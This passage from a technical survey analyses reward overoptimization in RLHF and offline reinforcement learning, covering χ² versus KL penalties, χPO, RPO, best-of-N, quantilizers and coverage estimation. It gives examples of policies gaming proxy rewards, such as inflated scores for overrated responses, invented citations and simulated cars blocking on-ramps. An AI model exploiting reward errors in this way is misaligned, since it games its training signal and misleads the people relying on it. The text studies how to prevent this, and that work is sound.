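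### Three measures of distance

Let w be the density ratio of a response. The table shows three ways to limit w. Each gives a different bound on the reward model's average overestimate on π's responses, in terms of its errors on π_ref's responses.

| Limit | Definition | Bound on the average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of log w over π's responses | (KL + log of the average of exp(t · error) over π_ref) / t, for any t > 0 |
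| χ² divergence | average of w over π's responses, minus 1 | √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error over π_ref |
| Cap | w ≤ C for every response | C · mean absolute error over π_ref |

If the density ratio of the policy to the data is at most C, the χ² divergence is at most C − 1, and the KL divergence is always at most log(1 + χ²). Neither bound holds in reverse, so a policy can have a small KL divergence and an enormous χ² divergence.

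Suppose π_ref gives a certain response with probability one in a million. The reward model overrates it by 10 points and is right about everything else. A new policy gives this response 5% of the time and otherwise keeps π_ref's proportions, so its average score is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points too high. Its KL divergence is

0.05 · log(50,000) + 0.95 · log(0.95) ≈ 0.49 nats,

which is far below the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 sampling. Its χ² divergence is about 0.05²/10⁻⁶ = 2,500, and its largest density ratio is 50,000. (Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of ½, which makes it 1,250.)

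The reward model's root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses is 0.01, so the χ² bound is √2501 × 0.01, or 0.5, which matches the true overestimate. The cap gives 0.5 as well. The KL bound can also reach 0.5, but only if we know the average of exp(t · error), which can't be calculated from the mean squared error on held-out responses. Assuming normal errors of the same size gives 0.01 × √(2 × 0.49), or about 0.01, which is 50 times too small.

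The difference is larger when an optimizer chooses the policy. Suppose the overrated response scores 10 and every other response scores 0. The table shows how often the best policy under each penalty gives the overrated response.

| β | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.00035% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.0011% |

The KL penalty lets the optimizer multiply the odds of the response by exp(10/β), while the χ² penalty lets it multiply the probability by only about 1 + 5/β. With the χ² penalty, the response doesn't reach a probability of 5% until β falls to 0.0001. But neither penalty depends on whether the score is correct, so the χ² penalty would equally limit a response that deserved its 10 points.

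### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound fails completely if large errors are common enough to make the average of exp(t · error) infinite for every positive t. Such errors are called heavy-tailed. For example, suppose that under π_ref the error exceeds T with probability 1/T³, for every T above 1. The mean squared error is only 3, but a policy can combine a tiny KL divergence with a huge overestimate by moving a little probability to the responses with the largest errors:

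| Size of error, T | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π | KL divergence | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | at least 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 0.005 | at least 100,000 |

The KL divergence falls as the overestimate grows, while the χ² divergence rises from 10¹² to 10¹⁹. The χ² bound remains valid because the mean squared error is finite.

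Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores with little KL divergence from π_ref while being no better than π_ref in true quality. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, they found that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality. The scores of the existing reward models they examined were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the heavy-tailed case, but a KL penalty can also fail when errors are bounded, as the example of the response overrated by 10 points shows.

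### χPO: a stronger penalty inside DPO

A χ² penalty is a form of pessimism. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over π_ref, and let C = 1 + χ² be the second moment of a policy's density ratio. The policy's score is too high by at most ε√C, and for any C,

ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β).

So a policy's true quality is at least its score minus βC minus the constant ε²/(4β). This lower bound holds for every policy at once, as the general argument for pessimism requires. In the example with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, the policy's score is 0.5 too high, the penalty βC removes 0.25, and the constant removes the other 0.25.

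A KL penalty has no such constant that depends only on ε. A response with probability p under π_ref can be overrated by as much as ε/√p without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. As p shrinks, this possible overestimate grows much faster than log(1/p), which determines the KL cost.

Huang and colleagues build the χ² penalty into DPO. The implicit reward in DPO comes from a property of the best policy under a KL penalty:

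reward = β · log w + a constant for each prompt.

Their method, χPO, replaces log w with the link function

w + log w.

The new term w comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, which is still needed because the best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then no longer holds. A KL penalty of any positive size prevents this, and its size doesn't affect the guarantee. χPO also clips the difference in implicit reward between two responses, so extreme density ratios can't dominate training.

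If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under a KL penalty can have density ratios as high as exp(R_max/β). Under the mixed penalty, the ratios are at most of order 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the first expression is about 485 million and the second is 21.

With n comparisons and the right β for a comparator policy π_c, χPO satisfies

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max · exp(2R_max) · sqrt(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

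where C is the comparator's second moment and V_max limits the differences in implicit reward. So χPO needs only single-policy coverage. If developers don't know C, they can choose a β that works for every comparator, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. The policy class must also contain the best policy under the mixed penalty. The exponential factor, which again comes from the Bradley–Terry model, is about 22,000 for R_max = 5.

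The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that each response has a single quality score. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to find such a policy, however many comparisons there are.

### Why no strength of KL penalty is right

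Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two prompts where choosing a better β doesn't fix DPO. On the first prompt, half of π_ref's responses are slightly better than the rest. On the second, half of its responses are a safe answer worth 0.5, and two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n). One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. The learner considers two reward functions, which differ only in which rare answer is worth 1.

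About 37% of the time, none of the n comparisons involves a rare answer to the second prompt. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.07 for 1,000 comparisons, DPO assigns about half the probability or more to the worthless rare answer. A larger β avoids this mistake but makes the policy too slow to favour the better responses to the first prompt.

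The resulting loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. χPO gives the worthless answer a probability of at most about 1/(βn). With β of order 1/√n, that is about 3% for 1,000 comparisons, and χPO's loss therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on summarization. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR dataset with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows how often each method won.

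| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO does much less damage than DPO when β is too small or training runs too long, though it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β is also a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies stayed closer to π_ref. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is easier to tune, but not that it performs better than a well-tuned DPO.

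### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces regularized preference optimization (RPO), which keeps the KL penalty and adds a second loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

The simplest example has three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beat b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so any policy that never gives b minimizes it. Such a policy could give the worthless response c half of the time, even though π_ref gave it only 10% of the time. The imitation loss removes this freedom by rewarding a high probability for a.

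In the theory behind RPO, Liu and colleagues start from a different objective. For each policy, they find the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the comparisons well, and then they choose the policy whose worst case is best. They prove that this policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n if the data cover the comparator. To obtain RPO, they reverse the order, choosing the reward function first and then the policy that is the best response to it. They prove that both orders give the same policy under a condition that holds if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

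Huang and colleagues call this convexity unrealistic for language models, and prove that RPO can fail without it. In their problem with the two rare answers, a learner that commits to a policy before a reward function chooses the safe answer, because it is worth 0.5 under both reward functions, while either rare answer might be worth 0. If the learner commits to a reward function first, it puts high probability on the rare answer that has the higher reward under that function. The imitation loss doesn't help when neither rare answer appears in the data, because it is then the same for both functions.

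The counterexample shows that RPO's guarantee needs some condition of this kind, but not how often real models violate it. A class of two functions is about as far from convex as possible, while a large network can come close to representing the average of any two functions it can represent, even though its training problem isn't convex in the weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference the order makes for a real language model.

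Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two families of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. As intended, RPO kept the probability of preferred responses notably higher than DPO did. GPT-4 rated RPO's responses above DPO's 56% of the time in one family and 54% in the other. With 150 prompts each, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored from 1 to 10, RPO had a small advantage in both families, scoring 7.38 against 7.28 in the first and 7.92 against 7.69 in the second.

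### Fast rates for KL-regularized learning

Recent theory seems more favourable to KL penalties. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that, with single-policy coverage, a learner can come within an allowed loss ε of the best policy using about η · D²/ε samples. Here D² measures coverage and 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. The usual rate is 1/ε², so for a loss of 0.01 this could mean 100 times less data.

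However, this loss is measured on the regularized objective, which is true reward minus the KL penalty. A policy can be nearly optimal on this objective and still fall well short in true reward, because the penalty makes the best regularized policy cautious. Compared with a comparator π_c, the loss in true reward is at most

ε + KL(π_c)/η.

If the comparator is 1 nat from π_ref, keeping the second term at 0.01 requires η = 100. With ε = 0.01, the sample size η · D²/ε is then 10,000 · D², which is the usual 1/ε² rate. Zhao and colleagues note that learning to maximize unregularized reward takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples.

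Their algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty bonus from the estimated rewards before applying the KL penalty, which protects it from overrated responses. DPO has no such bonus, so their result doesn't contradict the example in which DPO fails.

For χ²-type penalties, Zhao and colleagues prove the fast rate, again for the regularized objective, without a bonus or any coverage condition. This makes sense because a χ² penalty keeps the best regularized policy within the region that π_ref covers, so the learner needs no information from outside that region.

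### Penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy

When a policy makes many decisions in a row, its actions can stay close to the logged ones while the situations it reaches change greatly. Suppose doctors take a risky step in 0.1% of hours, and it causes permanent kidney damage. A new policy takes the step in 1% of hours and otherwise acts the same, before and after the damage. With γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time that patients spend with kidney damage rises from 9% to 50%, even though the KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.007 nats per hour.

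A penalty on the difference between the policies' occupancy measures would detect this. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for such a penalty. They start from a base policy and a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, measured over the base policy's visits. Let G be a new policy's gain in average reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of reward under the base policy. Then

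G_true ≥ (1/r) · ( G_proxy − sqrt((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the remainder's average under the new policy to sqrt((1 − r²) · χ²). Subtracting this limit from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the result.

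For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A policy that raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations must then raise the true reward by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations.

This result covers badly chosen rewards as well as poorly estimated ones, because r measures the reward's correlation with what the designers want. But r has to be positive, and the designers have to know roughly how large it is. For the raters who preferred invented citations to honest responses, the correlation is −1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a comparable guarantee.

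They tested these penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In the glucose simulator, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
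|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

The evidence for penalizing occupancy is stronger than the evidence for choosing χ² over KL. In the glucose simulator, no penalty on actions improved on the base policy, while both occupancy penalties cut the losses by about a third. The choice between KL and χ² made a large difference only in the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on only the states visited, not the actions taken. The table shows results at the best β for each penalty, which the researchers could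 identify because they knew the true reward. Developers who have only the proxy would have to choose β some other way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of settings.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because its response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. An agent that searches the web or holds a long conversation affects what it sees next, so the two kinds can differ.

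To compute an occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio by training a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. This requires running the new policy, which they could do in simulators. A hospital with only a log can't run it, for the same reason that it can't compute C_π.

### Limits built into sampling

A developer can also limit the density ratio without any training. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a policy called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's options, ranked by estimated value. No option is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The quantilizer therefore causes at most 1/q times the base policy's average harm, even if the harm comes from options that nobody has identified. Among all policies with the same cap on the density ratio, it also has the highest average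 estimated value.

Best-of-N sampling makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy. Best-of-1,000 would therefore give the one-in-a-million response at most 0.1% of the time, so its 10-point error would add at most 0.01 to the average score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% has the same limit. Both methods become less safe as they optimize harder, because a larger N or a smaller q raises the limit.

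Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this costs. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses to a prompt, and let C be the comparator's second moment. For large enough N, the loss of best-of-N relative to the comparator is at most of order

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Ignoring constants, with R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.56 at N = 100, about 0.31 at N = 400 and 1.0 at N = 10,000.

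The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose the model's only error is to overrate one response by a full point, and that response has probability 1/10,000. Then ε = 0.01. A sample of 10,000 responses contains it 63% of the time, and if it has the highest score, best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows like ε√N in some problems, and that in others no choice of N brings the loss below about ε^(2/3), which is 0.046 at ε = 0.01.

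No algorithm can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε√C, so there is room for improvement when C is small. But best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal if the comparator's largest density ratio is close to the ratio's second moment.

### Using more samples without optimizing harder

Best-of-N has this problem because N controls both how much the learner searches and how far its policy can move. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, uses N for the first and a χ² penalty of strength β for the second. For each prompt, it takes these steps:

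1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ such that the weights max{(score − λ)/β, 0} average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of sampled responses and accept each with probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55 and the weights are 3.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the method picks the top response with probability 87.5% and the second with probability 12.5%. With β = 0.3, it picks the top three with probabilities of about 53%, 28% and 19%, whereas best-of-4 always picks the top response.

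The weights approximate the best policy under a χ² penalty, whose density ratio never exceeds about R_max/β. Once N is somewhat larger than this, additional samples make the approximation more accurate but don't let the policy move further from π_ref. The loss is at most of order

ε√C + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the best possible rate. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 0.03, and the method needs a few hundred samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't weaken. Applying the same sampling method to a KL penalty could take on the order of exp(R_max/β) samples. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, compared with about 10 for χ².

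Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the model that generated the responses. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples. The pessimistic method had the same budget and used the best β for each case.

| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism / best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism / best-of-N | MATH: pessimism / best-of-N |
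|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Huang and colleagues suggest that these tasks suit best-of-N because answers are either right or wrong. An ideal policy then keeps only π_ref's correct answers, in their original proportions. These answers all have the same density ratio, so its largest value equals its second moment. They expect a bigger difference when quality comes in degrees, as with the correctness of a whole proof, but they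 didn't test this.

### When caution costs too much

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that pessimism wastes samples when high scores are rare and the reward model is reasonably accurate. Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0.5. Exponential weights exp(score/0.1), which correspond to a KL penalty, give the best response a probability of 13%. Linear weights 1 + score/0.1, which correspond to their version of a χ² penalty, give it only 0.2%.

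Their method therefore adjusts its caution to the pattern of scores for each prompt. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.2, one response in 100,000 scores above 0.9, while with κ = 5, 63% do. They call the second case heavy-tailed, meaning that many scores are close to the maximum, which is different from the unbounded errors that defeat a KL penalty.

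The method estimates κ from the highest scores in the sample and then chooses a penalty between KL and χ². For a penalty of order α, each response has the weight

[1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is now a fixed temperature. This approaches the exponential weight as α approaches 1 and is linear at α = 2. Many near-maximum scores push α towards 2, because Hsu and colleagues calculate that stronger selection then adds more error than it gains. If high scores are rare, α moves towards 1.

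The experiments tested the method with up to 1,024 samples per prompt, on the same three benchmarks and a set of general instructions. As the number of samples grew, the true quality of best-of-N's responses typically began to fall, while the pessimistic method stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the pessimistic one and avoided best-of-N's decline. Estimates of κ varied widely across prompts, which supports choosing the penalty separately for each prompt.

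The analysis may overstate the downside of pessimism because the linear weights leave out InferenceTimePessimism's cut-off λ, which can exclude low-scoring responses entirely. With a small β, the original method can also concentrate on a rare high score, but it then loses some of its protection. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their formula for α is a heuristic. The estimate also uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot distinguish a rare excellent response from a rare overrated one when both produce the same scores.

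## Can coverage be checked or improved before a policy is deployed?

A hospital with only a log can check part of its coverage. It can see whether a new policy would choose drugs that its doctors rarely gave, but it has much less evidence about the patient conditions those drugs would lead to. Language-model developers can measure more, because they can compute the probability of any response and easily sample new ones. In both settings, fresh data can improve coverage.

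### Estimating density ratios from a log

For every logged patient state, the hospital can compare the new policy's probability of giving each drug with how often doctors gave it. C_π also depends on how often the policy would reach each state, and the log may have very few records that help estimate this.

Suppose a drug was given in 10 of 100,000 logged hours, and the new policy would give it in 10% of hours. Each dose has a 5% chance of causing permanent kidney failure. Patients spend 0.1% of logged hours in kidney failure, but under the new policy, with γ = 0.99, they would spend about a third of their discounted time in it, so the density ratio for that state is about 330. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten logged doses caused kidney failure, in which case an estimate from the log would put the ratio at 1 or less. If one of them did, the estimate would be about 500. Logging another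 100,000 hours would not improve the estimate if the drug was never given in them.

A learner can estimate density ratios without modelling the transitions. By the telescoping lemma, every function f satisfies

(1 − γ) · E[f(s_0, π)] = E_{d^π}[f(s, a) − γ · f(s′, π)],

where s_0 is the patient's first state. Weighting the log by the density ratio w turns the right-hand side into an average over logged transitions:

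(1 − γ) · E[f(s_0, π)] = E_{d^D}[w(s, a) · (f(s, a) − γ · f(s′, π))].

The learner searches for weights that satisfy this equation for many choices of f. This method uses single transitions, so it avoids the long products that make importance sampling fail. However, wrong weights can go unnoticed if they satisfy the equation for every chosen f. The method is also limited by the shortage of records. If f is 1 in kidney failure and 0 elsewhere, the equation depends on how many of the ten logged doses led to kidney failure.

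Steier recommends estimating substitutes for coverage, such as density ratios and ridge leverage scores, and deploying a policy only if they are acceptable. A leverage score is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the quantity under the square root in the elliptical bonus. The hospital can compute it for the actions that the policy would take in logged states, which would probably show that the rare drug is poorly covered. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it doesn't measure coverage of the states that the new policy would make common. When coverage looks poor, Steier advises giving an interval for the policy's value instead of trying to improve the policy, and waiting for more data before deploying it.

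### Off-policy evaluation and model selection

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from a log that another policy produced. A hospital could use it to test candidate policies on held-out stays, but those stays have the same gaps in coverage as the rest of the log.

Importance sampling is subject to the curse of horizon described earlier. Methods that learn a value function or a transition model can do better, but they depend on the same coverage and function-class assumptions as the original learner.

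Ranking value functions by their error on held-out data can also put them in the wrong order. Function 1, from the earlier hospital example, is wrong only about the risky drug combination and has a mean squared Bellman error of 0.00025 on the log. A function 2 with a Bellman error of 0.05 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.0025, ten times that of function 1. But for the policy that often uses the combination, function 1 overstates the return by 10 points and function 2 by only 5.

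Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value from many candidates favours overestimates, as choosing among actions does. A second held-out set would correct the chosen policy's estimate if coverage were good, but it would not supply missing records.

Steier also describes a check on the function class. The user fits linear value functions to data from a random policy and tests whether held-out Bellman errors grow with the horizon. Growing errors suggest that the features are inadequate, but small errors show only that the functions fit the random policy's data well.

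### What language models make measurable

A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Developers who have both models can therefore compute the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) exactly for any response y to a prompt x. They can also estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from π and averaging the logarithm of this ratio.

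Summaries that depend on the largest ratios are harder to estimate. Suppose a response has probability 10⁻¹² under π_ref and 10⁻⁴ under π. The density ratio is 100 million, which adds 10,000 to the second moment but only about 0.002 nats to the KL divergence. A sample of 1,000 responses from π has a 90% chance of not including this response, in which case the estimated second moment may be close to 1. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is about 100,000.

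Such a response does little harm if reward errors are bounded. With errors of at most 10 points, it raises the average score by at most 0.001. Developers could instead estimate the share of π's responses whose ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 1,000. This is an ordinary proportion, so 1,000 samples are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. The threshold has to allow for response length, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long response even when its quality stays the same.

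The KL divergence is easier to estimate, but the ratio can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small, as earlier examples showed. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Importance of Online Data* that the ratio for a response can be as large as about exp(KL/π(y | x)).

Exact ratios to π_ref can also measure the wrong distance, because the reward model may have learned from an older model's responses. Suppose the older model cited sources in 0.1% of its answers, while π_ref does so in 20%. The density ratio between π_ref and the reward model's data is then 200 for citing sources, although π_ref's KL divergence from itself is zero. Developers can calculate density ratios to the older model if they still have it, but they can't if the responses came from people or from a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

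### What fresh data add

Running a policy shows which situations it reaches, and therefore which cases are worth labelling. Suppose an optimized policy invents citations in 5% of its responses, compared with 0.1% of responses in the reward model's training data. Raters who carefully check 100 of the policy's responses will find about five with invented citations, and will find none only 0.6% of the time. If they check 100 training responses, they will find none 90% of the time.

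The amount of fresh data a learner needs depends partly on coverability, the lowest all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* and proved that an online learner can benefit from low coverability without knowing which distribution achieves the lowest coefficient.

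Their proof concerns an existing algorithm called GOLF, which works like version-space pessimism in reverse. In each round, GOLF takes the following steps:

1. Among the value functions that fit the data so far, choose the one that predicts the highest return.
2. Run the policy that is greedy with respect to this function.
3. Add the new trajectory to the data and discard functions whose Bellman errors are now too large.

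If the optimistic prediction is right, the policy performs well. If it is too high, the telescoping lemma implies that the value function has positive Bellman errors on the states its policy visits, so new data from those states tend to reveal the overestimate. Low coverability limits how often this can happen, because there are soon few states left for new policies to reach that earlier policies rarely visited.

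When total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, the sum of GOLF's losses over T episodes is at most of order

H · sqrt(C_cov · T),

apart from logarithmic factors that include the size of the function class. C_cov is the coverability, and the class must be Bellman complete. With ten steps, reducing the average loss to 0.1 takes about 40,000 episodes in the chain, where C_cov is 4, and about 10 million in the tree, where it is 1,024. In a hospital, patients would bear these losses.

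Xie and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for efficient online learning. In offline learning, this condition means the logged data already include what the comparator does, but online it would mean only that some distribution covers the optimal policy. Such a distribution exists in every environment, because the optimal policy's own visits have a coefficient of 1, and in the tree, knowing that it exists does not help a learner find the best path.

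GOLF is hard to run because it searches over all the value functions it has not ruled out. Liu and colleagues show that a log with good coverage can make online learning computationally efficient as well. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses coverability to bound how much interaction is needed when the learner observes only a final outcome.

For low-rank environments, *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) shows how to build a dataset that covers every policy. Suppose the data at one step have an all-policy coefficient of at most d, the number of features. The learner takes random actions, which raises the limit at the next step to d times the number of actions. It uses the resulting data to estimate which states each policy would reach, then selects d policies whose mixture brings the limit back down to d. Without this selection, random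 actions could multiply the limit by the number of actions at every step.

### Sampling without new labels

Language-model researchers often call RLHF "online" when the policy generates new responses during training, even if a fixed reward model scores them. DPO is offline in this sense because it trains only on responses in the preference data. Song and colleagues prove that the two approaches need different kinds of coverage.

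Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which π_ref gives only the first two. Suppose β is 0.05 and DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 on each of them. Both probabilities are then exp(−0.01/0.05), or about 82%, of what they should be, and the remaining 18% goes to the third response. The preference data contain no examples of it, so DPO's loss does not register the change. The KL divergence from π_ref is infinite. (Real language models give every response some probability, so their divergence would be finite but could be very large.)

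RLHF samples from the policy and calculates the KL penalty on those samples, so it penalizes the third response as soon as the policy starts generating it. If learned rewards are at most R′ in absolute value, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies within this divergence of π_ref, while DPO needs coverage of all policies.

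This difference may be small in practice. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the allowed distance is 40 nats, and policies within that distance can have extremely large density ratios. Song and colleagues assume that the largest ratio within this distance is reasonably small. They also conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot succeed with single-policy coverage, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism.

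Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO. At each update, it calculates the DPO loss on preference data, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses those samples to penalize distance from π_ref. HyPO needs neither a reward model nor new labels. They tested it on summarization with three random seeds:

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
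|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO penalizes KL divergence directly, so its higher win rates are the more informative result, especially for the larger model. HyPO still won less often than PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. On an 8-billion-parameter chat model, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

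DPO can also benefit from shifting probability to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues give three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which are equally likely at first. Suppose the data compare only the second and third, and people prefer the second. A linear model learns to favour the first feature, so the probability of the first response might rise from 33% to 67% while the second falls to 24% and the third to 9%. If quality really is linear in the features, this is an improvement, because the first response is the best. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, as it does here, and this needn't be a failure.

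### Updating the reward model during training

HyPO can keep a policy near π_ref, but it collects no labels, so it can't learn that people dislike a response. The most direct remedy is to have people rate the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model, but doing this repeatedly is expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, R2M, which updates the reward model at every step without human labels.

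R2M feeds the policy's hidden states, the activations it computes while processing a response, to the reward model. An added attention module combines them with the reward model's representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as new preference data and trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores, which otherwise shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

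The table compares R2M with two alternatives, all using RLOO, an RLHF algorithm. The first two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the third gives win rates for summaries by a different model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
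| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise on Llama 3 reduced R2M's win rate to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model. R2M's policies moved further from π_ref than policies trained with the fixed model, but performed better.

It is less clear that R2M corrects errors caused by the shift. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen experiment and 78.6% in the Llama experiment, but those preferences came from the original dataset, not from the new policy's responses. The new training pairs also rely on R2M's own scores, so if it ranks an answer with invented citations highest, the update treats that answer as preferred.

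### Reusing imperfect reward models

Developers often have several imperfect reward models, such as one trained for another language or a formula that measures overlap with a reference summary. A policy trained on one of these may produce useful responses for people to compare. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose among these reward models when nobody knows in advance which is best.

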